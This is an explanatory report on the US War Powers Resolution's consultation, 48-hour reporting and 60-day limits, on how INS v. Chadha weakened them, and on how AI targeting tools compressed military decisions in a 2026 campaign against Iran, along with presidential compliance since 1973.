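# Checks on the use of force that depend on deliberation time, and AI-accelerated military decisions

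## Which checks on the use of force depend on time, and what is the time for?

In most democracies the executive (a president, or a prime minister and cabinet) commands the armed forces, and the legislature has some power to approve, oversee or end their use. Countries divide this authority differently, but many of their rules depend on giving people outside the executive hours, days or weeks to learn of a military action, argue about it and stop it if they object. Deliberation time here means the time a decision-maker or overseer has to learn the facts, consult, object and decide before an action takes effect.

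Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets and plan attacks faster, and some of their decisions take only minutes or seconds. The main American law on the president's use of force dates from 1973, and Congress has never changed its deadlines for the president. Whether such a law can still work depends on which kind of check it contains and what people are supposed to do with the time it gives them.

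### Consultation, notice and deadlines

Consultation takes place before an action, when the executive tells legislators what it is considering and asks for their views while it can still change its mind. Notice comes soon after the action, usually within hours or days, so that the legislature at least knows what has happened. A deadline ends an action after a set period unless the legislature consents to continuing it.

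The differences matter most when an operation is short. Suppose a raid begins at midnight and is over by breakfast. If the executive consults legislators beforehand, they can argue against it. A written notice two days later gives them a record, and perhaps someone to hold responsible, but it comes too late to stop the raid. A two-month deadline never applies. Short operations are common. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* draws on a New York University collection of the unclassified reports that presidents have sent to Congress. Nearly 40 of them concerned actual or imminent hostilities that the president described as a rescue or a response to a threat. In 30 of those cases, the operation was over within one or two days, before the report reached Congress. Notice and deadlines therefore do little to constrain a brief operation, however slowly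 or carefully someone decided on it. The figure is not evidence that presidents were evading the law, because rescues are the cases where the need for haste is clearest. Consultation fails when the decision itself is made too quickly for anyone to be asked.

### The War Powers Resolution, section by section

The U.S. *War Powers Resolution* (1973), which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto after the Vietnam War, contains all three kinds of check. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president applies both to sending forces into hostilities and to keeping them there. Section 2 recognises only three grounds on which a president may send them: a declaration of war, specific authority in a statute, or a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces.

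Section 3 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, and to keep consulting until the forces are out. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025) recounts that in 1973 the House Foreign Affairs Committee rejected the idea that informing members amounts to consulting them. For the committee, consultation required that the decision still be pending, that the president take part in person, and that members have all the relevant information. The statute includes none of these conditions and sets no minimum period for consultation. Skipping consultation has no automatic consequence, and the word "possible" lets a president argue that there was no time for it.

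Section 4 deals with notice. Unless Congress has declared war, the president must send a written report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours of any of these events:

- US forces enter hostilities, or a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent.
- US forces equipped for combat enter the territory, airspace or waters of a foreign nation, except purely for supply, replacement, repair or training.
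- US forces arrive in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign nation.

This 48-hour report must set out the circumstances that made the action necessary, the legal authority for it, and its expected scope and duration. The 60-day clock starts only when forces enter actual or imminent hostilities. The statute does not define "hostilities", and presidents have disputed the word's meaning since 1975.

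Section 5(b) sets the clock, which starts when the president submits the report or when the report falls due, whichever is earlier, so withholding the report does not stop it from starting. After 60 calendar days the president must end the use of force unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorised the action, has extended the period by law, or physically cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. Counting the 48 hours allowed for the report, an operation can run for about 62 days. The war on Iran, for example, began on 28 February 2026 and reached its deadline on 1 May, as Zengerle noted in *Explainer-Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?* (2026). The president can add up to 30 days for a prompt withdrawal, but not to finish the war, by certifying in writing that the safety of the troops requires continued force while they withdraw.

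The obligation in section 5(b) takes effect even if Congress does nothing, as Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) stresses. This default is unusual, because congressional silence tends to help the president elsewhere in the law of war powers. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, describes how government lawyers treat two centuries of congressional inaction as acquiescence in a broad presidential power to use force.

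Section 6 also sets a timetable for Congress to authorise the action within the 60 days. Members must introduce a bill by day 30 of the clock. The first chamber's committee must report it by day 36, and the full chamber must vote by day 39. The other chamber's committee must report by day 46, and that chamber must vote by day 49. If the two versions differ, a joint committee must report by day 56 and both chambers must vote by day 60. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress has never used this procedure in full and has typically moved faster. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, before the law existed, and passed the 2001 authorisation three days after the attacks of 11 September.

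Section 5(c) was meant to let Congress order forces home from unauthorised hostilities abroad at any time, without waiting for the clock to run out. Congress would do this by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass by simple majority and which does not go to the president for signature or veto. Section 7 allows each chamber 15 days in committee and three more to vote. If the chambers disagree, they get six days to reconcile their versions and another six to vote again. Even this fast track can therefore take 36 days, or 48 if the chambers disagree.

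### INS v. Chadha and the veto-proof majority

Section 5(c) lost most of its force in 1983 through a case about the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a citizen of Kenya who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration service had suspended his deportation, but immigration law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a suspension, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people. The House voted without first distributing the text of the resolution, and it kept no record of how members voted.

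In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto". It held that when Congress changes the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislature, both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution under section 5(c) passes both chambers but is not presented to the president. The war powers law was not before the Court, but Justice White's dissent called section 5(c) that law's key provision and warned that the ruling would end nearly 200 other legislative vetoes. White wanted the Court to decide on narrower grounds and leave matters such as war powers to later cases.

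Most lawyers have since treated section 5(c) as probably invalid, although nobody had litigated the point when Anderson wrote in June 2026. A minority takes a different view. The campaign group Demand Progress maintains that Congress designed section 5(c) to be legally binding, unlike ordinary concurrent resolutions, and that the real question is whether it is constitutional. The law professor Michael Glennon has argued that the Court could distinguish war powers from immigration, because the Constitution gives Congress express authority over war. Just Security doubts that the Court will draw that distinction soon.

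Congress responded to *Chadha* later in 1983 with a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but can be vetoed by the president. The procedure applies only in the Senate. A committee has ten days to consider the measure, after which a simple majority can bring it to the floor for at most ten hours of debate. The Senate first passed a joint resolution under this procedure in December 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). It concerned the war in Yemen. Both chambers passed a successor in 2019, but the president vetoed it.

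Since *Chadha* in 1983, Congress has needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop a war if the president vetoes its resolution. With every seat filled and everyone voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators can keep an unauthorised operation going. For this reason, Bridgeman, Pomper and colleagues (2019), in *The War Powers Resolution*, count *Chadha* among the developments that most weakened the law. Just Security calls the result an inversion of the constitutional design, in which a president needs a majority of Congress to start a war.

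During the Iran war, the House passed a concurrent resolution under section 5(c) by 215 votes to 208 on 3 June 2026, and the Senate adopted it by 50 to 48 on 23 June. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that no such measure had cleared both chambers before. A White House official said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), and President Trump did not withdraw the forces. The same votes would have fallen short of overriding a veto by 67 in the House and 16 in the Senate.

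The resolution may still matter in court. Anderson points out that some judges have suggested they would be more willing to hear a war powers dispute once Congress had formally opposed the president. In September 2026 the advocacy group NIAC Action sued to have the war declared unconstitutional, as Hurowitz reported in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (2026). Within the War Powers Resolution, though, the 60-day clock is now the only widely accepted way to end hostilities without a two-thirds vote.

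### What people are supposed to do with the time

Some of the time is for gathering information. The 48-hour report has to cover the facts and the expected course of the action, and Congress can ask for more. The report must also name the legal authority for the action, which gives the president a reason to consult a lawyer, who can then object. Hours or a few days may be enough for this work, and a well-organised government with good communications can do it faster than the government of 1973 could.

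Dissent and public argument take longer. In its account of consultation, the House committee assumed that members would give opinions the president might not like, and that the president would hear them before deciding. In *Chadha* the Supreme Court quoted the nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story, who thought that a legislature checked only by its own will rarely keeps a question "long enough under its own view" to see all sides of it. The Iran votes give some idea of how long opinion takes to change. Seven joint resolutions failed in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions failed in the House before a few legislators, most of them Republicans, changed position. By then the war was less popular and had passed its 60-day limit. The House majority formed 95 days after the war began, and it is hard to see what technology would have produced it in a week.

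Congress can vote very quickly when members already agree, as it did in 1941 and 2001, but having more time does not make members willing to vote. In the roundtable that Bridgeman and colleagues introduced, the law professor Matthew Waxman argued that most members of Congress would rather avoid hard votes on war and peace, and that this is unlikely to change. If he is right, some apparent failures of timed checks happened because people had the time and did not use it.

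### Why the drafters wanted delay, and when they did not

The draft US Constitution gave Congress the power to "make" war. On 17 August 1787, the delegates debated whether Congress could act quickly enough to use it. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought the House of Representatives would be too slow and preferred the Senate alone, as Ruhl recounts in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (2026). Pierce Butler, also of South Carolina, wanted to give the power to the president, who he argued would not make war without the nation's support. No other delegate backed Butler. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed replacing "make" with "declare", which would leave the president free to repel sudden attacks, and the convention agreed.

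George Mason of Virginia supported the change and gave a blunt reason for delay. According to Madison's notes, reproduced in the National Park Service's *War Powers of Congress*, he was "for clogging rather than facilitating war; but for facilitating peace". *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records that Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut thought it should be easier to get out of a war than into one. Since *Chadha*, the position has been close to the reverse, even though the *Chadha* majority also defended slowness. It accepted that the Constitution's procedures often seem "clumsy, inefficient, even unworkable" and held that the framers had knowingly chosen those burdens to keep power in check. In war powers, applying that principle took away the quickest tool Congress had for stopping a president.

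The War Powers Resolution of 1973 addressed a narrower worry. After years of fighting in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia that they believed Congress had never validly authorised, its drafters feared a war that grew by degrees without a vote. Sixty days is a sensible limit for that problem. They also wanted the president to be able to act quickly when necessary, so the law deliberately allows the use of force before Congress debates it.

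The case for executive speed is as old as the case for delay. Under the Articles of Confederation, the previous US constitution, a state could fight without the consent of Congress when the danger was "so imminent as not to admit of a delay". At North Carolina's ratifying convention, James Iredell defended having a single commander-in-chief because military operations need "secrecy, dispatch, and decision", which he said only one person can supply. Both arguments are strong, but Iredell was talking about commanding an army and the Articles' exception was for self-defence, so neither justifies letting one person start a war because it would be quicker. The hard cases are at the boundary of the self-defence exception. Faster weapons shift that boundary, because the more often a threat leaves no time to consult, the more often a president can say that it resembles a sudden attack.

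### Where AI enters

Military writers describe command as a decision cycle in which commanders repeatedly gather information, interpret it, decide and act. The best-known version is "observe, orient, decide, act", from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Boyd argued that the side that goes through the cycle faster gains an advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Decision compression means shortening this cycle, in this report through AI. It gives commanders a constant reason to treat any pause, including one for oversight, as a disadvantage.

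An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. It might combine drone video with intercepted signals, mark a vehicle as a probable missile launcher and suggest which aircraft should attack it. An officer then approves or rejects the suggestion. How much judgement the officer exercises depends on how much time they have and what they can see besides the recommendation.

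An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. For example, some tanks carry a defensive system that detects an incoming rocket and fires at it before the crew could react. People still decide whether to switch such a weapon on, where, and for how long. This is advance delegation, in which someone authorizes an action before an event so that no new decision is needed when the event occurs. Any deliberation has to happen beforehand.

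Sixty days is a little over five million seconds, and the checks and decisions at issue are spread across that whole range.

| Interval | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| 60 days, or up to 90 with the extension | Unauthorised hostilities must end under the War Powers Resolution |
| Days to weeks | Parliaments in some other democracies debate and vote on a military operation |
| 48 hours | The president's written report to Congress falls due |
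| One to two days | Many American rescue and defensive operations begin and end |
| No fixed minimum | Selected members of Congress learn of a covert action, a secret attempt to influence conditions abroad |
| Minutes | A national leader decides how to respond to warning of a nuclear attack |
| Seconds | An officer accepts or rejects a target that an AI decision-support system recommends |
| Seconds or less | An autonomous weapon selects and engages a target |

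## How much has AI shortened military decisions?

The time between finding a target and hitting it had already fallen much of the way from months to minutes before today's AI. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, estimates that in the Second World War and in Vietnam, up to six months could pass between collecting the intelligence for a bombing raid and flying it (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). In the American campaigns after the 2001 attacks, drones over Yemen or Afghanistan sent video to the United States within seconds, and the aircraft that found a target could also fire at it (Newcastle University, 2026). AI has mainly sped up the desk work between surveillance and the strike.

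### The targeting sequence, step by step

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the London think tank RUSI, distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, planners identify and locate the target days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during operations or within 24 hours of the attack. Most of the scrutiny of a deliberate target happens before the aircraft take off, so a high number of strikes in one day does not prove that anyone decided on them quickly.

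The sequence begins with finding and identifying possible targets. American forces do much of this with the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and image-recognition models draw a box around each possible target. Before Maven, analysts had to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes on paper printouts, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven programme, recalled that people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

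People still have to check what the software finds. Captain Timothy Hawkins of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg (in a report reprinted by Jewish World Review) that AI did the initial screening of incoming data in the Iran campaign so that analysts could concentrate on verification. But on the first day of the war, a missile struck a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and American intelligence had apparently missed that it was separated from the base about a decade earlier. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) concludes that targeting was moving faster than verification. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike to old data and a lack of human diligence. Both explanations can be true,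 since the error was years old and a slower process would have given people more chances to catch it.

The next step is ranking the targets. Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder. The standard American cycle for planning air strikes allows 24 hours to develop and rank the target list. Staff have recently done most of that work in spreadsheets and slides, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Headquarters struggle to keep their copies consistent, and an old copy can still list a site that someone else has moved to the no-strike list.

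Matching weapons and aircraft to the targets takes another 30 hours in the standard cycle, some of which overlaps with the ranking. Maven can now compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that getting from identifying a target to acting on it used to involve "eight or nine systems", with people moving the data between them. The Guardian reported that the software also recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect algorithms to schedule aircraft well, as they already do for delivery vans, but doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons without experienced planners.

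A military lawyer also advises the commander on the consequences of a strike, and militaries have begun to use AI in this step too. RUSI lists collateral damage estimation among the tasks that Maven's tools support, and a Palantir application can search written reports for signs of civilians near a target. There are so many reports that searching them by hand at the speed of the targeting cycle is very hard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. No public data show how long legal review took before AI or how long it takes now. This gap is serious because raising objections is a large part of the lawyer's job.

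An officer then approves or rejects the target. Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target, according to Defense One. There is no published approval time for the Iran campaign either, but the army's goals for decision speed have been published. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If 20 people shared the work and each decision needed only one person, each would have 72 seconds per target.

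Once someone has approved a target, the details must reach the unit that will attack it. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in December 2020, passing a target digitally took 743 minutes (just over 12 hours). By August 2024 it took less than one minute, Brigadier General John Cogbill told a conference that MeriTalk (2024) covered. This is the clearest public before-and-after comparison, but it comes from exercises and measures the time taken to pass on a target, not the time spent deciding whether to attack it.

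The last step is to assess the damage and decide whether to strike again. Defense One points out that Maven could help with this before it had language models. Faster assessment lets commanders choose the next targets sooner, which shortens the whole cycle. However, there are no published times for this step in Iran.

Claims about the sequence as a whole are larger and harder to check. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold increase, but gives no baseline for either. Probasco reports that, with Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The army can use such efficiency to work faster, handle more targets or employ fewer people.

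### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). The later counts come from US Central Command (CENTCOM). Phillips (2026) took the three-day figure in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* from a fact sheet, and Kurdistan24 took the ten-day figure in *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) from the command's social media account. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the 13-day figure, and a later edition gives the total for 6 April.

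| Time since the war began | Targets struck by US forces | Approximate daily average since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | More than 1,700 | 350 |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | 470 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 330 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 280 |

The official counts closest to the first week are the ten-day figure and the count of more than 2,000 targets that Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March.

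The figure for the first 12 hours is weaker. The Guardian, in an article reprinted in Madan's *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, reported almost 900 strikes by the United States and Israel together. Others then repeated the number with different meanings. Tollast and colleagues connect it with the American operation alone and attribute it to "some reports", while Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* (2026) describes 900 strike sorties, which are flights. The number should not be treated as measuring the same thing as Caine's figure. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, explains that one target may take several strikes and one strike may use several bombs.

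All the official counts come from the side doing the bombing. Airwars took them at face value and found that the two countries together hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, more than the American-led coalition hit in its first six months of bombing Islamic State. CSIS describes the American first-day total as ten times what was possible before Maven. The increase over 2003 is smaller. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening of the Iran campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq, which planners organised without Maven.

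It is uncertain how much of the pace was due to AI. Jones told Fortune that strikes of that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without it. Georgia Tech (2026) gives more weight to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, analysing targets and coordinating attacks. The sharp fall to roughly a third of the pace after the first day fits that explanation, because American forces opened with a list they had already prepared. Caine said that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against those targets. But hitting about 300 targets a day for weeks requires a steady supply of new or updated ones, and AI probably made more difference in providing those.

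Accounts also differ on what the language model did. The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together suggested targets. Defense One maintains that Claude did not recommend targets itself and served as an interface to Maven's other models. In a video on 11 March, Cooper said that AI could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds, but he named no systems. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported. That statement does not specify how much time those humans have or which options the software has already removed. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in the campaign unclear.

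Israel went through a similar change earlier. Before October 2023, its air force would have run out of worthwhile targets if it attacked 100 to 200 a day, according to the Israeli magazine +972, cited by Airwars. An AI system called the Gospel then began to produce targets much faster. In September 2024 Israel reported striking 1,600 targets in Lebanon in one day, more than the United States struck on its first day in Iran. Later that week the daily number fell to 280. For both Israel and the United States, the first-day count was exceptional, and the lasting change was that they no longer ran out of targets. The magazine +972 also reported that an operator reviewed AI-selected targets only very quickly before a strike.

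### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

Seven weeks before the war, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed an explicit goal. In a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, he ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told commanders to treat cycle time as a decisive variable and to regard moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

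Much of the memorandum concerns how quickly the Pentagon buys and installs software. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive internal requirements that cause delays. The memorandum also covers combat decisions, with a project called Agent Network that is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Project leaders must demonstrate progress every month and report how quickly they deploy their systems and how long operational cycles take.

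The unclassified text does not require a corresponding measure of how long people spend reviewing recommendations or how often they reject them. An officer who takes an extra hour to check a target will make the figures look worse, and the benefit of the check may not appear in them. The memorandum mentions Congress only as a source of money. But the board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it cannot waive the deadlines in the War Powers Resolution.

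### Strikes, campaigns and wars

The War Powers Resolution covers the decision to start or continue using force, not the choice of each target. Whether AI has weakened its checks therefore depends on which decisions AI has shortened. The evidence that AI has shortened decisions is much better for single strikes than for campaigns or wars.

For single strikes, the Scarlet Dragon times document a large reduction in one step, and Cooper's statement supports a broader reduction. But software cannot speed up everything. A radio signal may come from a headquarters, a decoy or a street full of civilians. Tollast and colleagues expect that forces will often need a second sensor to confirm what they have found, and that other units will be competing for that sensor. They conclude that many decisions will still need several stages of human judgement.

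A campaign plan decides which targets forces will attack, in what order and with what. The standard air planning cycle takes 72 hours, a figure that dates from the Vietnam War and still appeared in a 2024 Air Force manual. *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, argues that AI could speed up steps that take 60 of those hours, but the system it proposes does not yet exist. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two saw the delay repeatedly frustrate the commander, General Tommy Franks. The main evidence that AI shortened campaign planning in Iran is one anonymous source, who told the Washington Post that AI had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", as quoted on the link blog skybrian. That may describe how staff revised the plan once the fighting began, since the opening plan had taken months or years.

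There is no sign that AI shortened the decision to go to war. American forces, including an aircraft carrier group that crossed the Atlantic, spent about 30 days moving into position. President Trump gave the final order at 3.38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the first strikes began at 1.15 the next morning, more than nine and a half hours later. The president had time to consult legislators both before and after giving the order.

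Caine said that the attack took place in daylight because of a "trigger event" involving Israeli forces. The first wave killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, while senior commanders were meeting in his compound, according to Forces News' *One thousand five hundred strikes in 24 hours*. A meeting like that may last only a few hours, which put pressure on the timing. Better surveillance, some of it using AI, will probably reveal more of these brief opportunities, and each one gives a leader a reason to decide before it passes. AI could plausibly shorten the decision to start a war in this way, although the Iran case does not establish that it did.

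### When the weapon sets the pace

Moving forces often takes far longer than analysis. The B-2 bombers that struck underground sites in Iran flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States. Even if planning such a mission took a minute instead of a day, the president would still have many hours to call it off, provided the crew could receive the message.

Defenders can have much less time to decide when a weapon is already on its way. Missiles that Israeli aircraft are thought to have launched at Iran travelled at hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound, and gave little warning. This problem is decades old. In the 1980s, American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switched that mode on. People making the decisions themselves could also make deadly mistakes under time pressure. In 1988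 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system had worked as designed, but its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress (Kreps, 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). Removing AI from air defence would not give such a crew more time.

### The forecasts of "hyperwar" and "flash war"

A "hyperwar" is a future conflict in which machines carry out almost the whole decision cycle and people have little part in individual decisions. Amir Husain, who co-wrote a book with that title, told Fortune that AI already helps to interpret satellite and electronic data and to make tactical decisions, and that some drones must act without human guidance when an enemy jams their signals. These are parts of a hyperwar, but in Iran people planned the campaign, a president ordered it and, according to Central Command, people made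 the final decision on each target.

A "flash war" would be a sudden escalation that nobody chose. It is named after stock-market flash crashes, in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. In a flash war, one side's automated defences might respond to a movement by the other side's drones, whose systems would treat the response as an attack and fire back. This could happen only if both sides had already given their systems the authority to fire. Flash wars remain a forecast, and the Iran war began very differently, after a month of visible preparation.

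AI may also affect political control more gradually. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that faster operations will change "how political control is exercised over force", partly because AI selects the options that commanders see. They present this as their own view and give no example of a political decision that AI has shortened. The mechanism is still credible. For example, a president who asks for options on Monday and receives three detailed plans that afternoon may never hear about a fourth that the software ranked too low.

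### Could faster analysis leave more time to think?

Doing one part of a decision faster can leave more time for the others. Suppose intelligence gives a government 72 hours' warning of an attack. If preparing a response takes all 72 hours, leaders must commit almost at once. If AI cuts the preparation to 12 hours, they have 60 hours to question the intelligence, consult legislators and try diplomacy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar argument about supplying ammunition to artillery units. Staff who can produce a delivery plan in minutes may respond faster, or they may spend longer reviewing the plan and exploring alternatives. Hawkins's account of AI in the Iran campaign, in which software did the sifting and analysts did the checking, follows the same logic.

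The argument is sound when something outside the government's control sets the deadline. When leaders choose the moment themselves, as the United States did in Iran, they can use the time AI saves to act sooner instead of deliberating longer. Existing incentives also favour speed. The January memorandum rewards shorter cycles, and meeting the army's target of 1,000 decisions an hour would use the time saved to make more decisions. Slow planning used to give outsiders some time by accident, because a government that needed weeks to prepare an attack could not launch it immediately. Moving ships and aircraft still delays a large war. For a small strike by forces already in the region, planning may have caused most of the delay, and Congress benefits from faster planning only if the president chooses to give it some of the time saved.

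## Did presidents keep to the 48-hour and 60-day limits between 1973 and 2025?

Presidents usually reported within 48 hours. They obtained authority from Congress for the largest wars of the period and finished many smaller operations within 60 days. But when an unauthorised conflict lasted longer, their lawyers argued that the 60-day clock had not started, had restarted or no longer applied. Most of these disputes took place before AI had any part in choosing targets, and members of Congress often had weeks or months to act.

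### Reports within 48 hours

Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, analysed all 105 unclassified 48-hour reports that presidents filed through 2019. President Ford sent the first in April 1975, about moving refugees to safer parts of South Vietnam. Nixon filed none and Carter only one. The Congressional Research Service counts more, 168 by March 2017, because it includes follow-up reports. The law requires these at least every six months while the operation continues, and presidents now combine them in a single document, according to Brookings (2020).

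Presidents tend to use the whole 48 hours. Clinton reported the bombing of Yugoslavia in March 1999, George W. Bush the first strikes on Afghanistan in October 2001, and Obama the strikes on Libya in March 2011, each two days after the action began. The reports often give little detail. Of the 105 reports, 68 described the expected length of the action only in general terms, such as until the mission was complete. Another 29 gave a specific period, and in 24 of those cases the operation had lasted less than 48 hours. Bridgeman accepts that the length of a new conflict is hard to predict, but says the Defense Department generally makes such estimates and so knows more than Congress learns.

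Presidents did not report every military action. The Reagan administration reported a clash with Libya in 1986, but not the shooting down of Libyan jets by American pilots in 1981 and 1989. From late 1998 until the 2003 invasion, American aircraft repeatedly attacked Iraqi air defences while enforcing no-fly zones, and no president reported these incidents under the War Powers Resolution. Bridgeman also found no report of a hostile cyber operation. Even so, presidents have complied with the 48-hour rule much better than with the rest of the law, perhaps because they lose little by reporting.

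### Conflicts that Congress authorised or that ended in time

Congress has only once passed a law declaring that the 60-day clock had started. In September 1982 President Reagan sent 1,200 Marines to Beirut as part of a multinational peacekeeping force and told Congress that they would not engage in combat. In August 1983, fighting between Lebanese factions killed two of them, and Reagan reported again without acknowledging hostilities. On 29 September, within the 60-day limit, Congress passed a resolution that dated the start of the clock to 29 August. In return for Reagan's signature, it let the Marines stay for 18 months. In October a suicide truck bomber killed 241 American troops, and in February 1984 Reagan announced that the Marines would leave the city, more than a year before his authority ran out.

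Congress also authorised the 1991 Gulf War, the campaign that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, each time before the main fighting began. Two smaller invasions ended within the 60-day limit without authorisation. Combat troops left Grenada after 51 days in 1983, and the extra forces sent to Panama in December 1989 left after 55 days.

An operation that ends on day 59 has met the deadline but was not necessarily lawful. Section 2 of the law gives a short list of grounds for using force, and section 8 states that the law gives the president no new authority. *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) points out that both are hard to reconcile with how people sometimes read section 5(b), as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason. In Bridgeman's data, 38 reports concerned actual or imminent hostilities, and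 in 34 of them the president relied on constitutional authority alone. Half of those 34 covered operations with purposes beyond responding to threats, rescuing or evacuating Americans, and protecting embassies.

The longer conflicts, shown here with the shorter ones for comparison, produced most of the arguments about the clock.

| Operation | Length | What happened to the 60-day clock |
|---|---|---|
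| Lebanon, 1983 | Authorised 31 days after the start date set by Congress | Congress allowed 18 months |
| Grenada, 1983 | 51 days | Combat troops left in time |
| Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Six reports over almost ten months | Reagan treated each clash as separate |
| Panama, 1989–90 | 55 days | The additional combat troops left in time |
| Somalia, 1993–94 | About ten months from renewed fighting to the withdrawal date | Clinton's officials called the fighting intermittent |
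| Kosovo, 1999 | 78 days | Government lawyers treated a funding law as authorisation |
| Libya, 2011 | 222 days | Obama denied that American forces were in hostilities |
| Islamic State, from 2014 | Several years | Obama relied on the 2001 authorisation after 46 days |
| Boat strikes, 2025 | More than 60 days | An official denied that the strikes were hostilities |

### Reports that leave the start of the clock in doubt

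The 60-day clock can start without a report, but Congress and the president may disagree about when or whether it started. Of the three events that require a report, only actual or imminent hostilities start the clock. Ford cited that trigger in May 1975, after American forces retook the Mayaguez, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. No president cited it again in the reports the Congressional Research Service counted. Presidents usually write that they are reporting "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution and do not identify the trigger. Bridgeman's researchers had to infer from the texts that another 37 reports concerned hostilities.

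The phrase lets a president inform Congress without conceding that the law is binding. Administration officials have argued that if the Constitution gives the president independent power to use force, Congress cannot end that power by "the mere passage of time". They have also warned that a public deadline encourages enemies to hold out and increases the danger to American troops.

The constitutional objection is weaker than it may appear. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 1980 that Congress may, as a general matter, impose a 60-day limit, and in 1993 it thought the limit valid "in most circumstances", according to opinions quoted by Just Security. Those opinions are more careful than the common claim that every president since 1973 has considered the law unconstitutional. The worry about encouraging an enemy is more serious, although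 Congress can remove it by authorising the war.

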